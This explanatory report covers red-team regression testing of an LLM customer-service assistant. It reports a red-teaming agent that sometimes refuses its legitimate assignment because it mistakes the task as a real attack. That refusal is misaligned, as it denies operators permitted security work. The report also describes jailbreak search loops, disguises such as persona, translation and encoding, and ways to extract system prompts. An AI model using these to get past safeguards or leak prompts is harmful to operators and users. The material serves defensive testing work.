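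However, new attacks are a poor way to measure whether a prompt has changed for the worse. If the attacker model produces better attacks this week than last, an unchanged prompt will look worse. Zhou's framework addresses this by separating the search for new attacks from repeatable testing. In the exploration stage, people or automated attackers search freely for anything that makes the application break its rules. In the consolidation stage, the team reviews the successful attacks, turns some of them into reproducible test cases and adds them to the permanent suites. Zhou also recommends keeping a compact "frozen" suite of important cases and past failures, and rerunning it when the model, the prompt templates or the document collection changes.

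Suppose a developer finds during exploration that a customer can get a late refund by claiming that an employee approved it on the phone. She first repeats the attack to see how often it works, since an attack that succeeds only once in fifty tries would make an unreliable test. She then saves the message, the test order and the judge's rule, and fixes the prompt. From then on, the attack should fail to get a refund. If it succeeds after a later edit, the weakness has returned.

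Conversations are harder to save as tests, because the customer's second message responds to what the assistant said in the original run and may make no sense if the assistant now says something else. The developer can replay the customer's messages anyway, which keeps the test constant but can weaken it. She can also save the instructions to the model that plays the customer, so that its messages fit the assistant's new replies, though the attack can then vary from run to run.

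Zhou based the framework on existing research and on experience with a help assistant in clinical research software, where one risk was that the assistant would comment on patients' treatment instead of explaining the product. Zhou acknowledges that nobody has yet evaluated the framework across several organisations, so there is no evidence on how many incidents it prevents. The case for the two stages rests on the logic of the comparison. Each stored attack also targets a weakness that somebody has already found, and real attackers can look for others.

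### How REPRO searches for an attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed's REPRO automates the exploration stage. It sends text to a model and reads the answers, as any customer could, and needs no access to the model's internals. A compressed Mistral model with seven billion parameters writes the attacks on a single consumer graphics card. Each search concerns one "behaviour", meaning a harmful request that the target model should refuse, such as a request to write malware. The search has five steps:

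1. The attacker model writes 24 variants of a starting attack. If earlier searches have left successful attacks in REPRO's cache, up to eight of the 24 places go to those.
2. REPRO sends all 24 to the target, and Qwen3-8B judges the answers. If it accepts one as a success, the search ends.
3. If all of them fail, REPRO sorts the refusals into six types, such as ethical objections and claims of inability. It then chooses ways to rewrite the attacks, favouring methods that worked before but still giving neglected ones a chance.
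4. The attacker model rewrites the best attempts and combines features of two or three of them. It reviews its own drafts and discards those that it expects to fail.
5. The three best attacks stay in the pool with their scores, 21 new ones join them, and REPRO goes back to step 2.

In 211 recorded searches, REPRO needed a median of 24 queries to the target. That is exactly the size of the first batch, so in more than half of the cases the attack worked before the search had properly begun. The mean was 161 queries, and the longest search took 5,589, which is the first batch of 24 and 265 further rounds of 21. A team that planned its budget around the median would run out on the difficult cases. (Alotaibi and Ahmed write that these searches covered five models, but their table lists four. It also records 90 searches against one model on a benchmark of 50 behaviours, so some behaviours must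 appear more than once.)

The cache of old successes probably helped keep the median low. In an experiment with the cache switched off, the median search against GPT-4o-mini took three rounds, or 66 queries. That experiment used requests from a different benchmark, which may have been harder, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the cache.

REPRO eventually succeeded on every behaviour it tried against all 36 models in the main evaluation. The models came from 11 families and included GPT-5-nano, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1, but none of the strongest models of late 2026. The 100% success rate is less impressive than it looks, because each search continued until the judge accepted a result or REPRO ran out of rounds. A wrong acceptance therefore also ended the search and counted as a success, a limitation that Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge.

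Their table of disagreements shows that Qwen3-8B was the most lenient of the three judges, which contradicts their main defence that it is strict and that GPT-4 or Mistral would have reported even higher rates. Of the 237 replies that Qwen counted as successes, GPT-4 rejected 54 (23%), and it accepted only six that Qwen had rejected. The totals for the three judges agree across the table only if Qwen is the most lenient. Their re-scoring of successful attacks with the instructions from two published benchmarks found no errors, but it didn't use the judge models that those benchmarks specify. The 365 replies are too selective a sample to show how far the 100% is inflated, but the claim that it can't be inflated is wrong.

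Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that a team run a focused search for attacks whenever it updates its model or a prompt template, save the attacks it finds, and replay them on each later version to see whether old weaknesses have come back. This is Zhou's two-stage practice, with the exploring automated. Alotaibi and Ahmed noticed that attacks found on Grok 2 often worked on Grok 3 and Grok 4.1 with little adaptation, which suggests that old attacks stay useful, but they did not measure this systematically.

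None of these experiments involved an application like the shop's. REPRO attacked models under their providers' default settings, using single-message requests for general harms. Its design allows a comparison of empty, minimal and strict system prompts, but Alotaibi and Ahmed don't report one. The shop could aim the same kind of search at its refund rule by rewriting the judge's instructions. If the shop's rules were about as hard to break as REPRO's behaviours, testing 20 forbidden outcomes would take about 3,200 requests per prompt change. The rules might be easier to break, since no model maker has trained its model to enforce the shop's 30-day refund rule.

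### An assessment run by an AI agent

REPRO still needs someone to set it up. The security company Dreadnode, where Dheekonda and his co-authors work, has built an agent to do the setup too. An operator describes in ordinary language what to probe, and the agent picks the attack methods and judges, runs them and writes up the findings.

In the case study, the agent attacked Llama Scout, a Meta model, with 68 goals related to harmful content and bias. It used three methods. One grows a tree of attack variants and prunes the weak branches, another refines attacks through a graph, and the third starts a harmless conversation and gradually escalates it. The agent ran some attacks undisguised and disguised others with techniques such as a persona, a translation or an encoding. In about three hours, it completed 674 attacks with 7,727 individual tries and reported an attack success rate of 85%.

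The paper's breakdown gives a lower figure than the headline 85%. Of the 674 attacks, it classes 401 (59.5%) as full jailbreaks, 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals. The 85% matches 573 "findings", 152 more than the full and partial successes combined, and exactly 152 findings have the lowest severity rating. The headline rate therefore seems to include 152 answers that the same table counts as refusals. Without them, it would be 62%.

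One model, Kimi K2, both wrote the attacks and judged them, and nobody has checked its verdicts against an independent judge. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* adds that Llama Scout is a mid-size model from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about stronger systems. Dheekonda told the outlet that nobody had formally compared the agent with human experts, who still do better at long and subtle attacks. He also said that the agent sometimes refuses because its underlying model mistakes the assignment for a real attack. He had not coordinated with Meta, he said, before publishing Llama Scout's harmful answers.

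The claim that the agent turns weeks of work into hours has no measured baseline either. Dreadnode itself says a full assessment takes days. The three-hour figure is still believable as a measure of throughput, but the bottleneck then becomes the person who has to read the results. The agent labelled 232 findings critical and, as Help Net Security observes, somebody must decide which of them are real, which need fixing and which are errors of the judge. The shop could use an agent like this for occasional exploration before a large change. To compare two versions of a prompt, the developer would have to save the agent's choices and rerun them unchanged, which Dheekonda and colleagues say is possible from the command line or in code.

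### promptfoo, garak and PyRIT

Most teams will start with an existing open-source tool. Dheekonda and colleagues compare the main ones. They sell a rival product, but Dheekonda also helped create one of the tools, Microsoft's PyRIT.

With promptfoo, a developer describes the application, the attacks and the pass criteria in a configuration file. Plugins generate attacks for chosen weaknesses, and the tool grades the answers automatically. According to Techzine, promptfoo runs on a developer's machine or in a CI pipeline, and can compare the outputs of different models or configurations before a release. The configuration file can be kept in the same repository as the system prompt, so version control also records changes to the tests.

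NVIDIA's garak works more like a virus scanner. It comes with dozens of categories of probes, which send attacks, and detectors, which examine the answers. A developer can run it from the command line and get a broad picture of a model's weaknesses without writing any attacks. The standard probes can't include the shop's refund rule, so garak is more useful for checking a new model before the shop switches to it.

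PyRIT is a Python library. Users write a script that combines an attack method, converters that disguise the text (by translating or encoding it, for example) and a scorer that judges the result. It supports long conversations, images and audio. This is the most flexible of the three designs but requires the most expertise, so it suits exploration by a security specialist. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) divides the work in much the same way, but it compared the tools' documentation and did not test them.

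On March 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, the company behind the promptfoo tool, and would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents, once the deal was final. Techzine reported that completion still depended on the usual conditions. Agent Security Index now lists Promptfoo as part of OpenAI. RTTNews' *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security* (2026) notes that developers also use the tool to compare OpenAI's models with those of Anthropic and Google. The acquisition is therefore an issue, because OpenAI owns, or is about to own, a tool used to evaluate both its own models and its competitors'.

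Promptfoo has promised to maintain the open-source version and to keep supporting a range of providers. No published evidence shows that the tool has favoured OpenAI's models, and a bias in the open-source tests would be visible in the public source code. Slow neglect would be harder to spot, for example if new attacks were tuned mainly to one company's models or support for a rival's latest features arrived late.

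The danger is smaller when the developer compares two prompts on the same model, which is the shop's main use for these tests, than when she chooses a supplier. A tool that is too lenient with that model will usually be too lenient in both runs, but the same bias could decide a comparison between OpenAI's model and Anthropic's. She can reduce her dependence on the tool by storing successful attacks as plain text in the shop's own repository, keeping the tool at a fixed version during a comparison, and using a judge from a company that makes neither model.

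### Functional tests, static checks and runtime filters

Several other tests resemble red-team tests and may run in the same pipeline. A functional test checks whether the application does its job for an ordinary user. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues) describes a tool that writes functional tests automatically. The tool uses a language model to extract the rules for valid inputs and outputs from a prompt and generate test cases from them. In a trial with eight prompts and four models, its test cases led to more invalid outputs than those from another LLM-based generator that the researchers had built for comparison.

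Such a tool might use the shop's prompt to generate a functional test in which a customer asks for a refund after 45 days and the assistant should refuse. That customer is honest and asks only once, whereas the customer in a red-team test lies and keeps trying. An assistant that passes the functional test can still fail the red-team test.

Tests derived from a prompt also depend on what the prompt contains. If an edit deletes the refund rule and the developer regenerates the tests from the new text, the refund test disappears too, and the remaining tests pass. To catch regressions when a prompt changes, as Sharma and colleagues intend, the developer has to run the old prompt's tests on the new prompt. The forbidden outcomes of a red-team test belong in a separate document, so that no edit to the prompt can remove them.

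A static check examines the text of the prompt without running the model. It can search for passwords, confirm that the refund rule is still there, or reject any prompt that contains the discount code. It works better than an attack for the discount code because it finds the design mistake of putting the code in the prompt, whether or not an attacker could extract it. But like any keyword search, it would miss "resolve the issue as fast as possible".

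Runtime filters work on real customers' messages after release, and they protect the application, whereas a test only measures it. Zhou places them in a "guardrail" layer that checks the model's inputs and outputs using content filters, blocked-term lists and explicit policy rules. The filters are also part of the configuration under attack, and Zhou recommends testing them both alone and with the model.

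For the shop, this means keeping two sets of results. The first shows what a customer could obtain with the filter on, and the second comes from judging the assistant's answers before filtering. If the new line makes the assistant promise twice as many late refunds and the filter catches them all, the first set won't change, and a developer who checks only that set won't know that the shop is relying on the filter alone.

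## Telling a security regression from chance

Suppose the shop's developer sends 200 refund attacks to the old prompt and the same 200 to the prompt with the new line. Six succeed against the old prompt and ten against the new one, so the measured attack success rate rises from 3% to 5%. If she repeats both runs the next day without changing anything, she may get nine and seven. Before she blames the new line, she has to know how much these counts vary by chance.

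### Why the same attack succeeds once and fails the next time

Much of the variation comes from sampling. Because the model draws each token at random, its reply to a pushy customer may begin with an apology in one run and an offer in the next, and the rest of the answer depends on that opening. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how an agent amplifies such differences. One changed token can lead to a different tool call, which returns different information for the model to work from. In the paper's example of a support agent, the same message might lead to a clarifying question, an account lookup or a transfer to a human.

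They also list sources of variation outside the sampling. Applied to the shop's tests, the list looks like this:

| Source of variation | Example | How to hold it constant |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The reply opens with an apology or an offer | A fixed random seed, if the provider allows one and everything else matches |
| The provider's servers | The same calculation gives slightly different probabilities | Rarely possible with a hosted model |
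| The request | The application retrieves a different policy page | Save the complete request and replay it |
| Tools and data | Yesterday's 30-day-old order is now 31 days old | A frozen copy of the database and a fixed test date |
| Model version | A silent update | A dated version of the model |

Setting the temperature to zero removes only the first source. The model then always takes the most likely token, but the probabilities themselves can change slightly from run to run. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the changing order to batching, in which a server processes several customers' requests together. The size of the batch affects how the server divides up the additions, and it depends on how busy the service is, which no single customer controls.

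The lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding barely changes token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly changes those between 0.2 and 0.8. An attack that the model firmly refuses will therefore probably fail every time, whereas a borderline attack may succeed on some days and fail on others. Borderline attacks are also the most likely to change outcome after a small prompt edit.

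The effect can be larger in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports how much accuracy varied on a set of competition maths problems. The standard deviation was between 7.2 and 12.6 percentage points for a small reasoning model, depending on the batch size, compared with at most 1.9 points for an ordinary model of similar size.

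In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how much refusals vary. He sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and had a judge label each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 5% to 12% of the requests at temperature zero and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Some of these changes came from the judge rather than the model, including at least 9 of one model's 81 at temperature zero. The requests were undisguised and the models had between 7 and 12 billion parameters, so the shop shouldn't expect the same percentages from a large hosted model.

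A team that runs its own model can make the output repeatable. With Thinking Machines Lab's modified software, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a later version. Repeatable output helps a team reproduce a failure, but it doesn't measure how often an attack works, because a lucky refusal will repeat on every run. Testing at temperature zero also tests the wrong configuration if customers get answers at a higher temperature.

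If the developer compares today's run of the new prompt with last month's run of the old one, she can't separate the effect of her edit from that of a silent model update, of the kind Ma and colleagues studied. She should run both prompts in the same session and alternate between them, so that any change in the service affects both equally.

### Comparing two underlying rates

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, defines a regression in an AI agent as a fall in its true pass rate by more than a chosen margin. For attacks, the direction is reversed:

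p(new) > p(old) + δ

Here p is the true attack success rate and δ is the smallest rise the team wants to act on. If δ is zero, any true rise counts, but no test could reliably detect a rise of a hundredth of a percentage point.

The standard error shows how far a measured rate typically strays from the true one. For a rate p measured in n independent runs, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 6 successes in 200, this gives 1.2 percentage points, and for 10 in 200 it gives 1.5. The standard error of the difference between two separate runs is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or 2.0 points. The observed difference is also 2 points. If the two prompts were equally secure, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about three times in ten.

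A common 95% interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but it works badly for rare events. Bhardwaj uses the Wilson interval, which works better with small samples. For the 6 successes in 200, it runs from 1.4% to 6.4%. The new prompt's 5% is within that range.

The standard error is no use when every attack fails, because the formula gives zero. Instead, the developer can ask how high the true success rate, p, could be before it would be surprising for all n attacks to fail. The probability that they all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n. After 200 failed attacks, the shop can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1.5%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same reasoning to calculate that ruling out a 1% rate takes 299 attacks without a success.

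Two test runs with no successful attacks don't rule out a regression. If a prompt edit raised the true attack success rate from 0.1% to 1%, 200 attacks on each version could still produce no successes.

### How many runs the shop needs

Suppose the old prompt's true rate is 2% and the shop wants to detect a rise to 6%. It accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference where there is none, and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of independent runs needed for each version is

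n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 2%, p₂ is 6% and p̄ is their average, 4%. The result is about 376 runs per version. The 1.96 corresponds to the two-sided 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power. If the developer decides in advance to look only for a rise, she can replace 1.96 with 1.645 and needs about 296. Smaller rises are much harder to detect. To notice one from 2% to 4%, the two-sided test needs about 1,141 runs per version.

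The formula assumes independent runs, and repeats of the same attack are not independent. Suppose the shop has 47 attacks and runs each of them 8 times, which makes 376 runs. If an attack succeeded on its first try, it is more likely than the others to succeed on its second. Statisticians describe this resemblance by a correlation ρ, and divide the number of runs by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of repeats. With 8 repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 4.5, so the 376 runs are worth about 84 independent ones. The chance of detecting the rise falls from 80% to about 26%.

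More repeats would hardly help. With this correlation of 0.5, 47 attacks can never provide more information than 94 independent runs (47 / 0.5), however often each attack is repeated. The shop would do better to write more attacks and repeat each one less often.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the shop should estimate its own from earlier runs. The correlation could be substantial, judging by Larsen's data, in which at least three-quarters of the requests got the same label from all five seeds even at temperature 1.

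### What the shop gains by pairing

The developer sends the same attacks to both prompts, so she can compare the results attack by attack instead of comparing two totals. Suppose she runs 200 different attacks once against each version:

| | Fails against the new prompt | Succeeds against the new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails against the old prompt** | 187 | 9 |
| **Succeeds against the old prompt** | 1 | 3 |

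Four attacks (2%) succeeded against the old prompt and 12 (6%) against the new one. McNemar's test excludes the 190 attacks that gave the same result both times. If the edit made no difference, each of the other ten was equally likely to change in either direction, and the chance of nine or more changing from failure to success is 11/1,024, or 1.1%. A standard test that treated the two runs as separate groups would give 2.1%.

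McNemar's original statistic was (b − c)² / (b + c), where b and c are the numbers of changes in each direction. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) studied whether making a model cheaper to run also makes it less accurate. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, they recommend the coin-toss version because it is exact and tests only for deterioration. In a typical case, the model answers half the questions correctly and 10% of the results change, and pairing reduces the variance of the difference to about a fifth of its unpaired value. With this test, they could attribute accuracy drops as small as 0.3% to real deterioration.

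The shop would gain less, because successful attacks are rare to begin with. Their formula for the test's power can be turned into a sample size:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × f / δ²

where f is the share of attacks whose result changes. In the example, f is 5% and the rise is 4 points, so the shop needs about 245 attacks instead of 376. If an attack's result on one prompt said nothing about its result on the other, f would be 7.8%, the formula would give 381, and pairing would save nothing.

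Kübler and colleagues also advise removing test items that are unlikely to change, because they add cost without helping to detect a difference. This is risky for a security test, because a new line in the prompt may let through an attack that has always failed. It is safer to set aside attacks that nearly always succeed. Kaur calculates that an attack with a 90% success rate against both safe and unsafe systems provides no evidence about which kind is being tested. The shop already knows about the weaknesses these attacks exploit and should fix them.

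McNemar's test doesn't work directly on the 376 pairs from 47 attacks with 8 repeats each, because repeats of the same attack aren't independent. The developer can instead calculate each attack's success rate under both prompts and analyse the 47 differences. Subtracting the rates largely cancels out the variation that comes from some attacks being stronger than others.

How much precision she recovers depends on r, the correlation between an attack's true success rate under the old prompt and under the new one. If the success rates vary about equally under both prompts, the comparison is as precise as one between two separate groups of this many independent runs:

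47 / [ρ(1 − r) + (1 − ρ)/8]

| Correlation r between the prompts | Worth, in independent runs per version |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 150 |
| 0.8 | 289 |
| 0.875 | 376 |
| 1 | 752 |

A harmless edit leaves each attack's success rate unchanged, so r is close to 1 and pairing recovers more precision than the repeats lost. A real regression may make a few attacks much stronger and leave the rest unchanged, which lowers r, so pairing recovers less.

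### Testing many categories at once

The shop will want to test more than refunds. Suppose it tests 20 independent categories of attack, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. A harmless edit then has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of passing every test, and a 64% chance of causing at least one false alarm.

Bhardwaj applies the Holm correction, which limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. The developer sorts the categories by p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing had changed. She compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. The stricter thresholds require more runs. To detect the rise from 2% to 6% at the first threshold of 0.25%, she needs about 716 runs per version in that category, compared with 376 at an uncorrected 5%.

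She could also rerun any flagged category and act only if it fails again. The chance of a false alarm in both rounds is 0.25% per category, or about 5% across all 20. However, if each round has an 80% chance of detecting a real regression, the chance that both detect it is only 64%.

### When the judge makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the judge is always right. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the rate that an imperfect judge will report on average:

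reported rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

TPR is the share of successful attacks that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags. Suppose the shop's judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 3%. If the true success rate is 2%, caught successes contribute 1.8 percentage points to the measured rate and false flags contribute 2.94, for a total of about 4.7%. About 62% of the judge's flags are wrong because there are 49 failed attacks for every successful one.

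The same errors also make real regressions harder to detect. If the true rate rises to 6%, the reported rate rises to 8.2%. The reported difference between versions is 3.5 points instead of 4, and the false flags add noise, so detecting the regression takes about 785 runs per version, more than twice as many as with a perfect judge.

Using the same judge for both prompts is not enough, because its errors can change with the style of the answers. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two hypothetical systems, each with a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. They also cite evidence that measured success rates fall as answers get longer, and suggest judge errors as a plausible cause.

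This is a particular problem for the shop because the new line asks for shorter answers. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of the short refusals instead of 3%, the reported rate rises from 4.7% to 6.7% even if the number of late refunds stays the same.

The developer can correct the reported rate if she knows the judge's errors. Turning the formula around gives

p = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

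which recovers the true 2% from 4.7%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, with the error rates estimated from answers that people have labelled. Their confidence interval includes the uncertainty of those estimates, which is large at low attack rates. If people label 200 failed attacks to measure the 3% error, that step alone adds a standard error of about 1.4 points to an estimate of 2%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the number under the fraction line is then close to zero.

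For the shop, reading the flagged answers is simpler. In 376 runs at a true rate of 2%, the judge will flag about 18 answers, about 11 of them wrongly. A person who reads all 18 without knowing which prompt produced them can remove the false flags in a few minutes. This doesn't recover the successful attacks the judge missed, but a 10% miss rate lowers a true rate of 6% only to 5.4%.

### Stopping a test early

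If the new prompt fails 12 of the first 40 attacks, the developer doesn't need to run the other 336. But she can't check an ordinary p-value as the results come in and stop when it drops below 5%, because five evenly spaced checks raise the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) explains that ordinary p-values depend on rigid assumptions about how the tester collects the data. She can instead use a sequential test, which is designed for repeated checking.

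The oldest is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which Bhardwaj adapts to agents. It keeps a running score of how much better one hypothesis explains the results than another. To decide between a 2% and a 6% success rate, the developer proceeds as follows:

1. She starts at zero and adds ln(0.06/0.02), or 1.10, for every successful attack.
2. For every failed attack, she subtracts 0.042, because ln(0.94/0.98) is −0.042.
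3. If the score reaches ln(0.80/0.05), or 2.77, she stops and reports a regression.
4. If it falls to ln(0.20/0.95), or −1.56, she stops and passes the prompt.

The test passes the prompt after 38 failed attacks in a row, and reports a regression if three of the first 15 succeed. It takes about 71 runs on average, whether the true attack success rate is 2% or 6%. A fixed-size test needs about 116 runs to answer the same question with the same error rates.

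Neither figure is comparable with the 376 runs per version, because this test treats the old prompt's 2% as known. If the 2% came from a small run or an older model, an error in it may be mistaken for an effect of the edit.

Bhardwaj reports that sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78%, from 100 to 22. But the agents in that experiment passed every test, so it showed how quickly the method can approve an agent that never fails. It did not measure how well the method catches one that has got worse. His third verdict, "inconclusive", is more useful. His tool reports it when the evidence is too weak to pass or fail a version, and it is also the right verdict on the shop's 6 and 10 successes in 200.

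To compare two prompts, the developer can use a sequential version of the paired test. She starts with a score of 1 and ignores attacks that give the same result on both prompts. When an attack succeeds only against the new prompt, she multiplies the score by 1.8, and when it succeeds only against the old one, by 0.2. If the edit made no difference, these two outcomes are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. *CELEUS* (2026) gives the stopping rule for such scores, which statisticians call e-processes. She reports a difference once the score reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false alarm rate. The probability of a false alarm is at most α, whenever she decides to stop.

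In the example with 200 attacks, nine changes went against the new prompt and one against the old. The score would have passed 20 after six changes, or after nine if the one against the old prompt was among the first six. The developer has to choose the multipliers beforehand, and 1.8 and 0.2 work best if about 90% of the changes go against the new prompt.

Early stopping also makes the order of the attacks important. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which proposes stopping once an estimate is precise enough, requires a random order and a model that doesn't change during the test. If the shop runs its weakest attacks first, it may pass a prompt before trying the strong ones. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adds that the stopping point can differ between runs, which makes results harder to reproduce. The developer should therefore save the attack order and random seed with the result.

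## Prompt leaks and reproducible evidence of them

The shop's developer can judge a late refund just by comparing the assistant's promise with the delivery date. Prompt leaks are harder to judge because a model may invent instructions when a customer asks for its prompt. The developer needs a way to tell a real leak from an invented one, and a record that lets a colleague check her conclusion.

### What can escape

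Only some of the system prompt is confidential. The shop wants its assistant to tell customers about the 30-day limit, so a test that flags every sentence repeated from the prompt would flag correct answers. The developer has to list the parts that customers must not receive and the forms in which they could leak.

| What escapes | In the shop's assistant | What an outsider gains |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | The reply reproduces the system prompt word for word | A copy of the instructions, to reuse or search for loopholes |
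| A paraphrase | The reply explains that staff can settle serious complaints with a discount | The rules without the wording |
| A secret value | The reply contains the discount code | Money off the next order |
| Tool details | The reply names the order lookup and the input it takes | A target for further attacks |

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) counts both of the first two forms as leakage, including cases where the attacker pieces the text together from several replies. The four forms can occur separately. A reply containing only the discount code reveals almost none of the prompt's wording but does the most damage, so the shop should record which kind of leak it found.

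### Disclosure or invention

Suppose a test asks the assistant for its instructions, and the assistant replies that it is a helpful support assistant for an online shop, must be polite, and must never share other customers' personal data. The first two statements match the prompt, but the third appears nowhere in it. The model could have written all three without any system prompt, because many support assistants have instructions like these and a model predicts likely text. Someone who saw only the reply might well call it a leak.

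The developer has the real prompt and can compare the model's answers with it. The most reliable method is to put a canary in the prompt. This is a unique, meaningless string that proves a leak if it appears in an answer. There are about 5 × 10²⁸ possible 16-character strings of upper-case letters, lower-case letters and digits, so the model can't guess the canary. The proof holds only if the model couldn't have read the string anywhere else, such as in the attack message or a tool result. If every version of the prompt has its own canary, the developer can also tell which version leaked.

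Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, used a random string as a canary in an experiment called Nevan. Their most productive technique, requesting a French translation of the instructions, made 116 models output the string. Translation changes the words around a canary but usually leaves the canary unchanged.

Encoding is a bigger problem, because a search for the exact string finds nothing if the model writes it backwards, puts spaces between the letters or converts it to Base64 (a common way of writing data as plain characters). The judge can reverse common encodings before searching, but an attacker can think of others. Serpa and colleagues acknowledge that their exact search misses partial, encoded and paraphrased leaks, and they mention one partial leak, from Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, that they did not count.

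To catch partial leaks, the judge can search for any eight consecutive characters of the canary. A reply of 2,000 characters has about 2,000 places where one of the nine possible fragments could start, so the chance of an accidental match is about 18,000 in 62⁸, or less than one in ten billion. This search still misses an attacker who extracts one character per message.

A canary also detects only leaks that include it. If it is at the end of the prompt, the judge will miss a leak of the first half, and a model that summarises its instructions will probably leave out a meaningless string. The developer can put a different canary next to each confidential passage. Because canaries are part of the prompt, the version she tests and the version she releases should both contain them.

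Text-overlap scores measure how much of the wording escaped. One simple score is the share of the prompt's five-word sequences that also appear in the reply:

overlap = (five-word sequences in both prompt and reply) / (five-word sequences in the prompt)

A 120-word prompt has 116 five-word sequences. A reply that repeats a 30-word passage contains 26 of them and scores 22%. An invented prompt that opens with the same six words, such as "You are a helpful support assistant", contains two and scores 1.7%.

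The developer can measure how high an overlap score guessing alone can produce by running the same attacks on a control prompt in which she has replaced the confidential passages with different ones. Any overlap between those replies and the original passages must come from guessing. Overlap scores miss translated and paraphrased leaks, which share few word sequences with the original, and leaks of the discount code, which is a single word. They also rise when the assistant correctly quotes the refund rule.

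Outsiders don't have the prompt, so they can only compare repeated extractions. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), Yang, Zeng and colleagues asked an application's developer for confirmation where they could. Otherwise, they sent the same query ten times and treated the result as a possible leak if at least seven replies had consistent content. Two researchers then reviewed the conversations independently, and both had to agree. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) also checks whether the extracted text is consistent.

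Getting the same text from repeated extraction attempts is weaker evidence of a prompt leak than recovering a canary. A model may invent the same plausible prompt every time from the application's name and public description, particularly at a low temperature. Repeats within one conversation are even weaker evidence, because the model can copy its earlier invention. Agreement on a detail that nobody would guess, such as an unusual refund period, is much more convincing than agreement on an instruction to be polite.

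The seven-out-of-ten rule can also miss real leaks. A query that extracts the prompt half the time has only about a 17% chance (176/1,024) of succeeding at least seven times in ten attempts.

| What the reply contains | Canary string | Text overlap | Agreement across repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole prompt, word for word | Found | High | High |
| A translation | Usually found | Near zero | High, if the judge compares meaning |
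| An encoded copy | Missed until decoded | Near zero until decoded | High after decoding |
| Half of the prompt | Found only if it is in that half | Moderate | High |
| The discount code alone | Missed, unless the code itself is the canary | Zero | High |
| An invention | Absent | Low, apart from stock phrases | Sometimes high |

The best test for leaks of the shop's discount code puts a canary in its place. In the test copy of the prompt, the developer replaces the real code with a random string and leaves the sentence around it unchanged. A word like "SORRY10" would be a poor canary because a model might produce it by chance.

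### How often deployed applications leak

Yang and colleagues tested 1,200 public applications, 200 on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze. They chose applications that varied in popularity and purpose, and attacked them with queries collected from open security communities. In total, 1,064 applications (88.7%) leaked their prompts. The rate ranged from 81% to 93.5% across platforms.

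About 52% of the leaking applications, or about 553, had prompts that told the model not to reveal them. The researchers could not read the prompts of the 136 applications that didn't leak, so it is unclear how much this instruction helped. But even if all 136 had it, about 80% of the applications with the instruction (553 of 689) would still have leaked.

The paper offers an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it chooses the next one. At the start of an answer, attention shifts from the protective instruction to the attacker's request. The request's tokens get somewhat higher scores, and the softmax function, which turns scores into weights, exaggerates the difference. The weights grow exponentially with the scores, so a token that scores two points higher gets about 7.4 times the weight.

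Yang and colleagues propose a defence that adds trained numbers after the protective instruction to keep the model's attention on it. In their tests, it resisted leaks about as well as the best existing defences and kept the application over 33% more usable on average. It requires access to the model's internals, so a platform operator could use it, but a shop that rents a model through an API generally couldn't.

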